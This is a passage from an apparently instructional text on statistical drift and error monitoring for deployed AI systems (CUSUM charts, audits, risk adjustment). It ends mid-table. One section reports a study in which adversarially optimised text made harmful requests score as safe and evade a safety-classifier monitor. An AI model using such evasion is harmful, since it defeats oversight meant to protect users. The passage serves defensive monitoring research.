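A cleverer chart might do better than ten days, so it is worth knowing what the limit is. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, set up the problem in the form that statisticians still use. The operator fixes a minimum time between false alarms, $\gamma$, and looks for the rule with the shortest average delay in the worst case, meaning that the change comes at the moment when the past data leave the rule furthest from an alarm. For CUSUM, that is when the sum is at zero. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, restate the result. For large $\gamma$, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

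$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D(q_1 \| q_0)}, \qquad D(q_1 \| q_0) = \mathbb{E}_{q_1}\!\left[\log \frac{q_1(X)}{q_0(X)}\right],$$

where $q_0$ is the distribution of the data before the change and $q_1$ the distribution after it. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the change moves the data. It is the average amount of evidence for the change in each new observation.

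For normally distributed data whose mean moves by $\delta$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is $\delta^2/2$. A one-sigma fall therefore yields 0.5 units of evidence a day, so multiplying $\gamma$ by $e$ (about 2.72) adds two days to the delay. The table of alarm limits follows this pattern almost exactly. The formula is less accurate for the delay itself. With $\gamma = 469$ it gives 12.3 days instead of 10.3, because it holds only as $\gamma$ becomes very large. Because $\delta$ is squared, halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the best possible delay, a problem the section on gradual drift discusses.

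Because detection delay grows only logarithmically with the time between false alarms, many charts can be monitored together without a proportional increase in delay. Fifty systems like the example, each with its own CUSUM at $h = 5$, would together produce a false alarm about every nine days. Raising $h$ to 8.9 on all of them restores the overall rate to one every 469 days. This makes the time between false alarms on each chart fifty times longer, but raises the average delay only from 10 days to 18.

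CUSUM does so well because it adds up the right quantity. For a rise of $\delta$ standard deviations, the evidence in one day's rate is

$$\log \frac{q_1(z)}{q_0(z)} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

If $k = \delta/2$, this is what the upper sum adds each day, apart from the constant factor $\delta$. Bourazas (2026) therefore recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to catch, and gives 0.5 as the usual default, in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*.

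Lorden showed that Page's CUSUM rule approaches the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it achieves the shortest delay exactly, for any required time between false alarms. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved this again by constructing a random mechanism that chooses when the change occurs and showing that CUSUM is the best response to it.

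The theorem assumes that the operator knows the data's distribution before and after the change, that the observations are independent, and that there is one abrupt change, after which the new distribution persists.

Knowing the distribution after the change is the least realistic condition, but violating it does limited harm. A CUSUM tuned to a one-sigma shift still detects a two-sigma shift in about four days, though it isn't the fastest possible chart for that shift. Xie and colleagues describe an alternative, the generalised likelihood ratio, which tries every size of change and uses the one that fits the data best. The operator usually can't update this statistic from the previous day's value alone, so in practice the search covers only a recent window of data. Violating the other conditions is more serious because it can make false alarms many times more frequent than the formulas predict.

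### Weekly cycles and bursts of similar cases

Business traffic usually depends on the day of the week. Suppose the example system defers 19% of cases on weekdays and 22.5% at weekends, when customers photograph their documents at home, so the average is still 20%. With limits at 16.2% and 23.8%, about one weekend day in six sets off an alarm. Shewhart's chart then raises an alarm about every 18 days overall, instead of every 370. The weekend alarms reflect a real rise in the rate, but nothing is wrong with the system.

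An operator who calculates the standard deviation from the raw daily rates avoids most of these alarms, but makes real falls harder to detect. The weekly cycle inflates the standard deviation from 1.26 to about 2.0 points, so a fall of 1.3 points amounts to less than two thirds of a standard deviation. The better remedy is to give each day of the week its own expected rate and chart the deviation from it. Month-ends and public holidays need the same treatment if they affect the caseload.

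Bursts of similar cases cause a different problem, because cases that arrive together tend to be handled the same way. Almost all of a batch from one bad scanner may go to reviewers. If the 1,000 daily cases come in batches of ten, and the correlation between cases in a batch is 0.1, the variance of the daily rate is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times what the formula for independent cases gives. The standard deviation rises from 1.26 to 1.74 points, which is enough to make Shewhart's chart with the old limits raise a false alarm every 34 days, and the CUSUM every 53.

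The operator can fix this by measuring the standard deviation from the variation between comparable days instead of deriving it from the number of cases. If a single customer or scanner dominates the batches, the operator can also chart that source separately.

Bursts that last several days cause autocorrelation, meaning that consecutive days resemble each other. CUSUM is especially vulnerable to this because it adds up deviations that share a cause. Three days at two standard deviations above normal add 4.5 to the upper sum, just short of an alarm. The sum then takes about nine days to return to zero, during which another ordinary fluctuation may trigger an alarm about a burst that has already ended.

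Widening the limits to allow for autocorrelation restores the intended false-alarm time but slows detection. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) calculates this delay for a chart of the ratio between two measurements, with false alarms held at one in 200 samples. In one setting with samples of five, detecting a 10% rise in the ratio took 11 samples on average under weak autocorrelation and 48 under strong autocorrelation. The chart monitors manufactured products, so only the direction of the effect applies to deferral rates.

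Another approach is to predict each day's rate from the previous days and chart the prediction errors, or residuals. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) lists work on this going back to the 1990s. The generalised CUSUM that Xie and colleagues describe similarly scores each observation by its probability given all earlier ones. Under some technical conditions, its detection delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare.

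Residuals can make a lasting shift harder to detect after the first day. If half of each day's deviation normally carries over to the next, a lasting fall of 1.3 points appears in full in the first day's residual. From the second day, the prediction allows for half of the fall, so the residuals are only 0.65 points lower. They are also somewhat less noisy, but not by enough to compensate.

Assuming one abrupt change fits AI systems fairly well, because software updates and edited settings take effect at a particular moment and last until someone reverses them. How clearly a chart shows a single step depends on what the operator plots. With the staggered upgrades in Grampian, a chart for each mammography machine would have shown one large step, while a chart for the whole service would have shown four smaller ones.

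### An estimated baseline

Everything so far assumes that the normal deferral rate of 20% is known. In practice, the operator estimates it from a period when the system seemed to be working, and the estimate will have some error.

With 25 days of data, the standard error of the baseline is a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.25 points. If the estimate is off by that much, which is not unusual, the CUSUM's time between false alarms falls from 469 days to 192. The Shewhart chart's time falls less, from 370 days to 308. The CUSUM is more sensitive because it adds the same baseline error to its sum every day. A baseline of 100 days halves the standard error, and an estimate off by that smaller amount leaves the CUSUM with 351 days between false alarms.

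*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) similarly recommends at least 100 baseline samples if the designed interval between false alarms has to hold. In its simulations with 25 baseline samples, a chart designed to run for 30 samples between false alarms ran for anywhere from about 24 to 31. The chart is for short production runs, and a baseline error has more time to build up in one that has to run for a year.

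The average over many possible baselines can be misleading too. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even while the average run length increases. This happens because an unlucky baseline can also produce limits that are far too wide, and the resulting charts go so long without a false alarm that they raise the average. If half of all baselines gave a false alarm every 100 days and the other half every 1,000, the average run length would be 550 days, but half of the operators would still get a false alarm every 100 days.

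*Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) shows the same effect for moving-average charts of variability. For two-sided charts, a smaller baseline sample raises the chance of a false alarm by any given date. With fewer than 50 baseline samples, run lengths varied so widely that their average was a misleading basis for setting the chart's upper limit.

An operator has one baseline and therefore one chart. For charts without memory, *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves that once the baseline data are fixed, the time between false alarms is one divided by that chart's chance of a false alarm per observation. The review of measurement uncertainty therefore discusses a stricter target than a good average. The operator chooses a minimum acceptable time between false alarms, then sets the limits so that only a small share of possible baselines, perhaps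 one in ten, would produce a chart that falls short of that minimum.

The distribution of the data adds to the uncertainty. In simulations by Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*), one CUSUM setting gave false alarms more than twice as often on a classifier's performance measure as on normally distributed data.

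### When an alarm limit moves to a new population

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show that an alarm rule can behave quite differently across populations. KAISEN is a set of methods, including a CUSUM, for checking whether a clinical AI model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. Roy and colleagues tested the CUSUM on simulated patients, comparing those with commercial insurance to those who had none or were on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes.

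The researchers monitored the larger of two gaps between these groups, one in the share of true cases the model caught and the other in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. They calculated this figure for windows of 1,200 patients and used eight windows as the baseline. At window 20, they altered the scores so that the model missed more true cases in the disadvantaged group. They ran each of 16 simulated diseases with three random seeds (starting points for the simulation), for a total of 48 runs.

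The alarm limit was a multiple of the standard deviation in the baseline windows, with a fixed minimum:

| Alarm limit (baseline standard deviations) | Changes detected (of 48) | Average delay when detected (windows) | False alarms | Windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

On average, the results show the familiar trade-off between false alarms and detection delay, though the delays are slightly understated because they leave out changes that the chart never detected. But the results differed sharply between the three seeds. At a limit of 6, all 27 false alarms came from runs with one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from runs with another. The populations that produced false alarms had no missed changes. Raising or lowering the limit would therefore have helped one group of runs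 and harmed the other.

Roy and colleagues trace the misses and false alarms to the baselines. In the runs with most of the misses, the baseline windows were the noisiest, which made the change hardest to see and also led the rule to set the highest alarm limit. In the runs with the false alarms, the baseline average was lower and more variable, so ordinary windows could look like an increase.

The settings probably made this worse. With eight baseline windows, the standard error of their average is about 0.35 standard deviations if the windows are independent. The allowance $k$ in this CUSUM was only about 0.1 standard deviations. When a baseline is too low by more than the allowance, the sum climbs even though nothing has changed, and it eventually crosses any limit.

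The numbers are weak evidence about deferral rates because the patients were simulated, there were only three seeds, and the monitored gap can't be calculated without correct answers. But the mechanism applies to any CUSUM with an estimated baseline. All three seeds used the same simulator, and two real hospitals or two customers of a document-processing service would probably differ more than the seeds did.

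Roy and colleagues advise choosing the time between false alarms in advance, calibrating the alarm limit on data from the population where the system will run, and recalibrating when that population changes. They decline to recommend a default limit. A vendor of a deferral monitor therefore shouldn't ship the same limit to every customer, and a new customer, scanner or model version calls for a new baseline. Before recording a baseline, the operator should check by other means that the system is working properly, because a baseline recorded during a fault makes the fault look normal.

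Sometimes the normal rate is hard to determine but the harmful rate is clear. The example team can review 200 cases a day properly and would be overloaded at 350. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the usual problem for such cases. The operator fixes the acceptable delay in detecting one specified change, then makes false alarms as rare as possible across the range of conditions that might count as normal.

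Checking a chart's false-alarm time directly would take too long, since a year of logs should contain about one false alarm at most. The operator can instead build thousands of artificial histories by drawing whole weeks at random from a long stretch of normal operation. Using whole weeks preserves the weekly cycle and most of the short bursts. In each history, the first 100 days serve as the baseline and the chart runs on the rest, so the results include the effect of an unlucky baseline. The operator then raises $h$ until nine out of ten of these baselines give a chart with an acceptable time between false alarms. Artificially lowering the deferral rate partway through each history shows how much detection delay the higher $h$ adds.

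## Monitoring scores without knowing the correct answers

An operator can chart the deferral rate at the end of each day from the system's log alone, but correct answers come later, if at all. Kelly and colleagues counted only 23 cancers over the whole study at one of the two London screening services, but Google's system had recalled about 150 women there before the team first changed the system's cutoff. The log also contains every score, so an operator can chart other features of the scores besides the share below the cutoff.

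### Three ways to chart the scores

The deferral rate changes only when cases cross the cutoff. If a case's score drops from 0.99 to 0.91 but stays above the cutoff, the system still decides it automatically and the rate stays the same.

An operator can also chart the share of scores in a band around the cutoff, such as 0.85 to 0.95. Suppose this band normally holds 150 of the example system's 1,000 daily cases, with 60 below the cutoff and 90 above it. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes a similar measure called margin density, the share of cases close to a classifier's decision boundary. A sudden rise or fall in this share suggests that the data have changed. Charting every input variable separately causes more false alarms than charting margin density, because many variables hardly affect the classifier's decisions.

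The number of cases in the band also indicates how easily the deferral rate could change. With 60 cases between 0.85 and 0.90, an update that raised every score by 0.01 would push about 12 cases across the cutoff. The deferral rate would fall by 1.2 percentage points, which a CUSUM takes about eleven days to detect. If the band held twice as many cases, the same update would push about 24 across.

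A third option is to compare all recent scores with those from a baseline period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \,\big|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{baseline}}(x)\big|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores below $x$. At $x = 0.90$ this share is the deferral rate, so $D$ is never smaller than the change in the deferral rate. The KS statistic in effect checks every possible cutoff at once, which gives chance more places to produce a gap, so the alarm limit has to be higher. With 1,000 scores a day and a long baseline, $D$ must exceed 5.7 percentage points to keep the daily chance of a false alarm at 0.27%. For the deferral rate alone, the limit is 3.8 points.

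The table shows how far four changes would move each measure on an average day, in percentage points:

| Change in the day's 1,000 cases | Deferral rate (limit 3.8) | Share in the band (limit 3.4) | KS statistic (limit 5.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cases rise from 0.70 to 0.97 | 4.5, alarm | 0 | 4.5 |
| Half the band moves out, 30 cases down and 45 up | 0 | 7.5, alarm | 4.5 |
| 100 cases slip from 0.99 to 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 10, alarm |
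| Errors double at every score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.96 matters even though no case crosses the cutoff. If the scores are calibrated, it means three more errors a day than the usual 16.

### Comparing each case with its own expected rate

All three charts react to a change in the mix of cases. Suppose 200 of the example's daily cases are photographs, of which the system defers 120, and 800 are clean scans, of which it defers 80. If customers start sending 400 photographs and 600 scans, the system defers 240 photographs and 60 scans. The deferral rate rises from 20% to 30% and sets off an alarm, although the system still defers 60% of photographs and 10% of scans.

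Hospitals have the same problem when they monitor surgeons, because a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them. Stefan Steiner and colleagues devised the risk-adjusted CUSUM for this purpose. It compares each outcome with the probability expected for that particular patient, $p_t$. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the update as

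$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t), \qquad W_t = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{R}{1 - p_t + R\,p_t} & \text{if the event occurs} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1}{1 - p_t + R\,p_t} & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The event is a death or complication in surgical monitoring and a deferral in deferral monitoring. $R$ is the factor by which the odds of the event must change for the chart to be designed to detect it. One chart uses $R = 2$ to detect a doubling, and a second uses $R = 0.5$ to detect a halving. As in an ordinary CUSUM, each weight measures the evidence that one case provides for the change. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, describes these weights as optimal for average run length.

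Less expected outcomes move the sum more. Suppose the sum is 1.20 with $R = 2$, and the next case is a clean scan, which the system is expected to defer 10% of the time. If the system defers it, the weight is $\log(2/1.10) = 0.60$ and the sum rises to 1.80. If the system instead deferred a photograph, with an expected rate of 60%, the weight would be $\log(2/1.60) = 0.22$ and the sum would rise to 1.42. An automatic decision lowers the sum by 0.10 for a scan and by 0.47 for a photograph.

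This chart can also detect faults that a change in the caseload hides. Suppose photographs fall to 100 a day in the same week as a fault raises deferrals among scans from 80 of 800 to 140 of 900. The system now defers 60 photographs and 140 scans, 200 cases in all, so the deferral rate stays at 20%. The risk-adjusted sum, however, climbs by about 6 a day. With an alarm limit of 13, the chart would raise an alarm in two or three days. False alarms would be at least 442 days apart on average if the cases are independent and the expected rates are right.

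The expected rates usually come from a logistic regression on baseline data. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives an example in which the only predictor is the Parsonnet score, a measure of a patient's risk in heart surgery. The fitted probability of death is 2.5% for a patient with a score of 0 and 10.5% for one with a score of 20. A deferral monitor might use the document type, the customer and the day of the week as predictors.

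The choice of predictors matters because adjusting for the cause of a fault hides the fault. If an operator in Grampian had refitted the expected rates after the upgrades, with the mammography machine's software version as a predictor, the threefold jump in recalls would have looked normal. A plain deferral chart is still useful for tracking workload. A team that can properly review 200 cases has a problem at 300, even if every extra photograph deserves a review.

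### The share of negative mammograms

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tests an ordinary CUSUM on an AI that looks for breast cancer. The chart tracks the test negativity rate, the share of examinations that the AI labels negative, which can be calculated without knowing who has cancer. When this rate shifted abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart raised an alarm after 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Siegmund's approximation gives nearly the same figures, 5.2 and 282 days, for a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4.5$.

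The negativity rate, like the deferral rate, is the share of scores below a cutoff, $P(s < t)$, so the same chart works for both. The AI labels an examination negative when its score for cancer is below the cutoff. A low score on a mammogram therefore means the woman is probably healthy, whereas in a deferral system it means the answer is uncertain.

In screening, the negativity rate almost equals the specificity, the share of healthy women whom the AI clears, because nearly all the women are healthy. It barely changes when the AI misses more cancers. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI stops flagging the 7 it used to find, the rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points. Similarly, the deferral rate mainly reflects how many right answers go to people, because most of the system's answers are right. The 16 wrong answers that get through each day are only 1.6% of the caseload.

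In 2024, Prathapan and colleagues applied a noise-reducing filter to mammograms from women without cancer, and the share that the AI cleared rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. A CUSUM with $h = 5$ detected this change in about four days. The change was an improvement for these women, but because none had cancer, the experiment couldn't show whether the filter also made the AI miss more cancers.

Daily volume determines how many percentage points a change of 1.5 standard deviations represents. Prathapan and colleagues found that with an average of 40 examinations a day, a CUSUM set for a short detection delay should produce almost no false alarms in 60 days. But at 40 cases a day, the standard deviation of a 20% deferral rate is 6.3 points, so a shift of 1.5 standard deviations is 9.5 points. At 1,000 cases a day, the same shift is only 1.9 points. A clinic with 40 cases a day would need about 100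 days to detect a 1.9-point change with the CUSUM from the previous section. It could chart weekly rates instead, but it would still have too little data.

Live traffic is also less regular than these simulations. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers drew 100 examinations at random for each simulated day, which removed weekly cycles and batches of similar cases. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates CUSUM settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the expected delay in detecting a change of a given size. Its results depend on the standard deviation the operator enters.

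### Chest X-rays at two hospital trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested the risk-adjusted CUSUM at two large NHS hospital trusts in Britain. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The team ran two commercial AI products on past chest X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second, so the trial did not affect patient care. Each hospital processed its own images and shared only summary results.

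Luis and colleagues used a logistic regression on the patient's age and sex to estimate the expected probability that the AI would report each finding, such as an abnormal mass. They used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds and another to detect a halving. Because the expected probability varies between patients, no simple formula gives the alarm limit, so they simulated 5,000 runs without any change for each finding and chose limits that about 5% of the runs crossed.

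This 5% is the chance of a false alarm over all 898 X-rays in the study, so the limits are looser than they may sound. It corresponds to roughly one false alarm per 17,500 X-rays on each chart, or one every two and a half weeks in a system with 1,000 cases a day. An operator who copies the method should simulate runs as long as the intended period of monitoring.

The charts raised four alarms. The first product reported one kind of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings about the aorta less often. The second reported masses in the middle of the chest more often than expected. Neither vendor updated its product during the study. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. If each product had 20 findings with two charts each, we would expect four false alarms from the 80 charts. Without the correct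 diagnoses, the study can't show whether any of the alarms reflected a real fault.

These results come only from the first site because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late. A deferral monitor with the same retention policy would lose most of a 100-day baseline before it was complete, and nobody could later reconstruct what led to an alarm. The log should keep at least each case's score, the cutoff in force, the decision and the software versions.

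Luis and colleagues also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's output, another measure that needs no correct answers. Four readers at each site judged 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. At the first site, agreement stayed at around 72%. At the second, the fitted rate rose from 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. Those readers may have started deferring to the AI without checking (automation bias), or they may have learned when to trust it. Luis and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. The trend is also modest and comes from only four people, none of whom crossed the alarm limits on a CUSUM of their own decisions.

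The workplaces may explain some of the difference. The readers at the first site were experienced radiographers with dedicated sessions, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted the task around clinical duties and on-call work. If a deferral system shows reviewers its answer, the operator can chart how often they accept it. A rise in agreement would be a reason to check whether reviewers still catch errors, because the cutoff was chosen on the assumption that they do.

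### Safety classifiers under sudden change

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested the KS statistic on classifiers that score how likely a message to an AI system is to be unsafe. The 800 runs covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run began with 500 harmless messages, followed by 300 of a new kind, such as reworded harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules).

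The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the run. Leong ran it on 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest KS value in each, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of those values. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm.

By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in every changed stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or in the matching stream. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 messages, but it varied widely. The delay was about 24 messages when the classifier DeBERTa scored known jailbreaks, and 94 when Llama Guard scored harmful requests in Singlish, an English-based language of Singapore.

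These short delays came with frequent false alarms. About 5.6% of the unchanged 500-message streams raised one. At 1,000 messages a day, that means a false alarm at least once every nine days or so. The changes were also extreme, because the traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. Leong notes that the experiment measures how quickly the monitor detects a constructed change in the scores, not loss of accuracy.

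This kind of monitor has more trouble detecting smaller changes. If one message in ten is of the new kind, the distribution of scores in the window shifts by at most about 10 percentage points, apart from random variation, and may stay below the alarm limit indefinitely. A CUSUM can detect smaller changes because it keeps adding up evidence as messages arrive. In Leong's simulation of one classifier, the KS monitor detected changes reliably only when the new messages made up at least 20% of traffic, while a CUSUM detected them at 4%, after about 930 messages.

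Ordinary variety in the messages also caused false alarms. Leong set the alarm limit on messages from a single dataset, then ran the KS monitor on harmless messages from five sources, including creative writing and computer code. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixed traffic. The CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run but stayed between 6% and 7% in another, so its advantage on small changes still needs testing on realistic traffic.

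The most serious failure involved 22 harmful requests with added text that an algorithm had optimised to fool DeBERTa. DeBERTa gave most of them scores of about 0.01, the same as for safe messages. Its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because a chart of scores can't detect wrong answers whose scores look normal. Llama Guard, which the algorithm had not targeted, gave most of the same requests high scores, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. These figures are only a rough guide because there were so few requests.

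### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

Wrong answers can have normal scores even without an attacker. None of these charts moves under a pure conditional shift, but a batch of blurred scans sets them off even if selective risk stays the same. An operator who treats alarms as a measure of harm would therefore react to the blurred scans and miss the shift.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for testing for a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also supports this separation. It examined the effects of COVID-19's arrival and several artificial changes on chest X-ray data, and found that a model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed. Whether the tests detected a change also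 depended heavily on the number of images.

Estimating errors from the scores alone relies on calibration, so it can miss the effect of an update that breaks calibration. In a calibrated system, adding up $1 - s$ over the automatic decisions gives the expected number of errors, which is 16 a day in the example. The vendor update halves the gap between every score and 1, so the 800 cases that were already automatic now add 8 to the estimate, and the 120 newly automatic ones add 7.5. The estimate is still about 16, while the true number has risen to 31.

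Monitoring the inputs instead of the scores doesn't solve this either. Zamzmi and colleagues charted how far the features of each day's images lay from the average of the training images. In their simulations, the chart detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day. But a chart of image features can't detect a change in the right answers when the images stay the same.

Even so, there is a good case for charting scores. The faults in Grampian and London both changed the share of cases on one side of the cutoff, and an operator can chart that share every day with almost no effort. After the vendor update, a Shewhart chart of the deferral rate raises an alarm the same day. An audit of 20 automatic decisions a day would find about five errors a week instead of three, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

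Score charts also help find the cause, especially when the operator splits them by source. Suppose one scanner supplies 100 of the 1,000 daily cases, and a fault raises its deferral rate from 20% to 40%. The overall rate rises only to 22%, which a CUSUM chart takes about five days to detect. A Shewhart chart for that scanner alone has a 95% chance of raising an alarm on the first day, and the alarm identifies the faulty scanner.

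The Mayo Clinic in the United States has used even simpler charts to find faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count of runs for one algorithm dropped to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and the images no longer reached the software. Another chart showed a sudden peak in the number of times radiologists accepted, rejected or sent back an algorithm's results. The team traced the peak to one new user, who had been responding to results from the wrong algorithm.

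## Monitoring errors: audits, missing labels and late labels

Reviewers in the running example provide the correct answers, or labels, for 200 cases a day. But those are the cases the system sent to them, and selective risk depends on the 800 it decided itself.

Suppose the system records its own answer before it defers a case, and reviewers find that 40 of the 200 answers were wrong. This 20% error rate is ten times the selective risk of 2%, which is expected because the system was unsure about these cases. An analyst could plot the error rate against the score for cases below 0.90 and extend the curve to higher scores, but this assumes that the same pattern continues above the cutoff.

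Review data can still reveal some faults. If errors double at every score, the reviewers find about 80 wrong answers a day instead of 40. A Shewhart chart would catch this jump of seven standard deviations on the first day. But if a supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the system misreads the new ones with scores of 0.98, errors among the automatic decisions can double while the reviewers still find 40 a day.

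### Random audits of automatic decisions

The remedy is an audit, in which people check a random sample of the automatic decisions. If the example team audits 5% of them, it checks 40 a day. In 30 days it checks 1,200 and finds about 24 errors. The standard error of the estimated selective risk is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1200}} \approx 0.004,$$

so a month of audits places the risk somewhere between about 1.2% and 2.8%.

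Software should draw the sample, because auditors who choose their own cases may prefer the quick ones. The team also has to finish the sample on busy days. People are most likely to skip the audits on a day with 350 deferrals, and the system may also make unusual mistakes that day.

Auditing more heavily where errors are likely gives a more precise estimate of the error rate from the same number of audits. Suppose 300 of the 800 automatic cases score below 0.97 and contain 12 of the 16 errors. The best split of 40 audits is then 23 among these 300 cases and 17 among the other 500. The raw error rate in this sample averages 2.6%, above the true rate of 2%, because low-scoring cases are overrepresented. To correct this, the operator divides each error found by the probability that case had of being audited. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from 47 random audits.

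That gain is modest because the two groups aren't very different. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which develops a method for prioritising expert checks of labels, likewise reports that the savings shrink when cases are similar. Prioritising also leaves fewer audits for the highest scores, where they would be needed to catch a fault like the misread invoices.

Another way to save labels is to audit only after a score chart raises an alarm. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) compared this policy with labelling on a fixed schedule and with a new method that always labels a few cases and adds more when the scores look unusual. The tests used eight data streams, including old email for a spam filter and photographs of faces in which masks became more common. The new method gave the best trade-off between labels and monitoring accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons, and was at most 18% worse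 than the best policy in the others. Auditing only after alarms was on average 62% worse than the best policy. It can fail completely, because accuracy can drop without any change in the scores.

Ginart and colleagues also show that when accuracy drifts, an operator needs about eight times as many labels to halve the error in the estimated accuracy. Halving the sampling noise takes four times as many labels, and that number doubles because a more precise estimate goes out of date in half the time.

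Audit results can also be used to adjust the cutoff automatically. In the method of Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, a person checks every case below the cutoff and a random share $\gamma$ of the cases above it. The operator chooses $\alpha$, the share of all the system's errors that may escape a check. Each error that a person finds then moves the cutoff by

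$$\eta\,\frac{1 - \pi - \alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\pi$ is the probability that a person would check that case, which is 1 below the cutoff and $\gamma$ above it. With $\gamma = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.001$, an error found in a spot check raises the cutoff by 0.014, and an error found among the deferred cases lowers it by 0.00025.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that after $n$ errors, the expected share of errors that escape is within $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$ of the target, whatever happens to the scores or the cases. The example system makes 56 errors a day, including those in its answers to deferred cases, so this margin shrinks to five percentage points after a year. Larger steps would shrink it sooner but make the cutoff fluctuate more.

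The guarantee also covers the share of errors that escape, not selective risk. If errors double at every score, the 40 errors below the cutoff become 80 and the 16 above it become 32. The share that escapes stays the same, so the cutoff hardly moves, but selective risk rises from 2% to 4%. An operator who uses this method still needs to chart the error rate.

### Detecting a doubled error rate with 40 audits a day

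A CUSUM can monitor audit results one case at a time. As in the risk-adjusted chart, each result adds the evidence it provides for a change, here a rise in selective risk from 2% to 4%:

$$\text{wrong: } \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} = 0.693, \qquad \text{right: } \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} = -0.0206.$$

The average change per audit, ignoring the floor at zero, is negative before the rise and positive after it:

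$$0.02 \times 0.693 - 0.98 \times 0.0206 = -0.00634,$$
$$0.04 \times 0.693 - 0.96 \times 0.0206 = 0.00793.$$

An approximation based on the work of Abraham Wald, who developed sequential testing in the 1940s, turns these averages into waiting times. For an alarm limit $h$,

$$\text{audits between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{0.00634}, \qquad \text{audits to detection} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{0.00793}.$$

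One false alarm a year means one in $365 \times 40 = 14{,}600$ audits. Solving the left-hand formula for this number gives $h = 4.59$, and the right-hand formula then gives 453 audits, or about 11 days.

A simpler and more cautious choice is $h = \ln\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now the required number of audits between false alarms. This kind of CUSUM always averages at least $e^h$ audits between false alarms, so the limit meets the requirement without any approximation. In the example, $h = \ln 14{,}600 = 9.59$, and detection takes about 1,080 audits, or 27 days. False alarms would be more than 150 years apart, which is far longer than the operator asked for.

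Wald's approximation ignores overshoot, the amount by which the sum exceeds the limit when it crosses. Each error adds 0.693 at once, so the overshoot averages about 0.23. With $h = 4.59$, the time between false alarms is therefore closer to 460 days, and the detection delay is closer to 12 days. Lowering the limit to about 4.36 gives the intended 365 days between false alarms and a delay of 11 days.

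While the sum climbs, the system makes 32 errors a day instead of 16. The calibrated chart therefore allows about 180 extra errors before the alarm, and the cautious one about 430. More audits shorten the delay:

| Share of automatic decisions audited | Audits a day | Days to detect a rise from 2% to 4% | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
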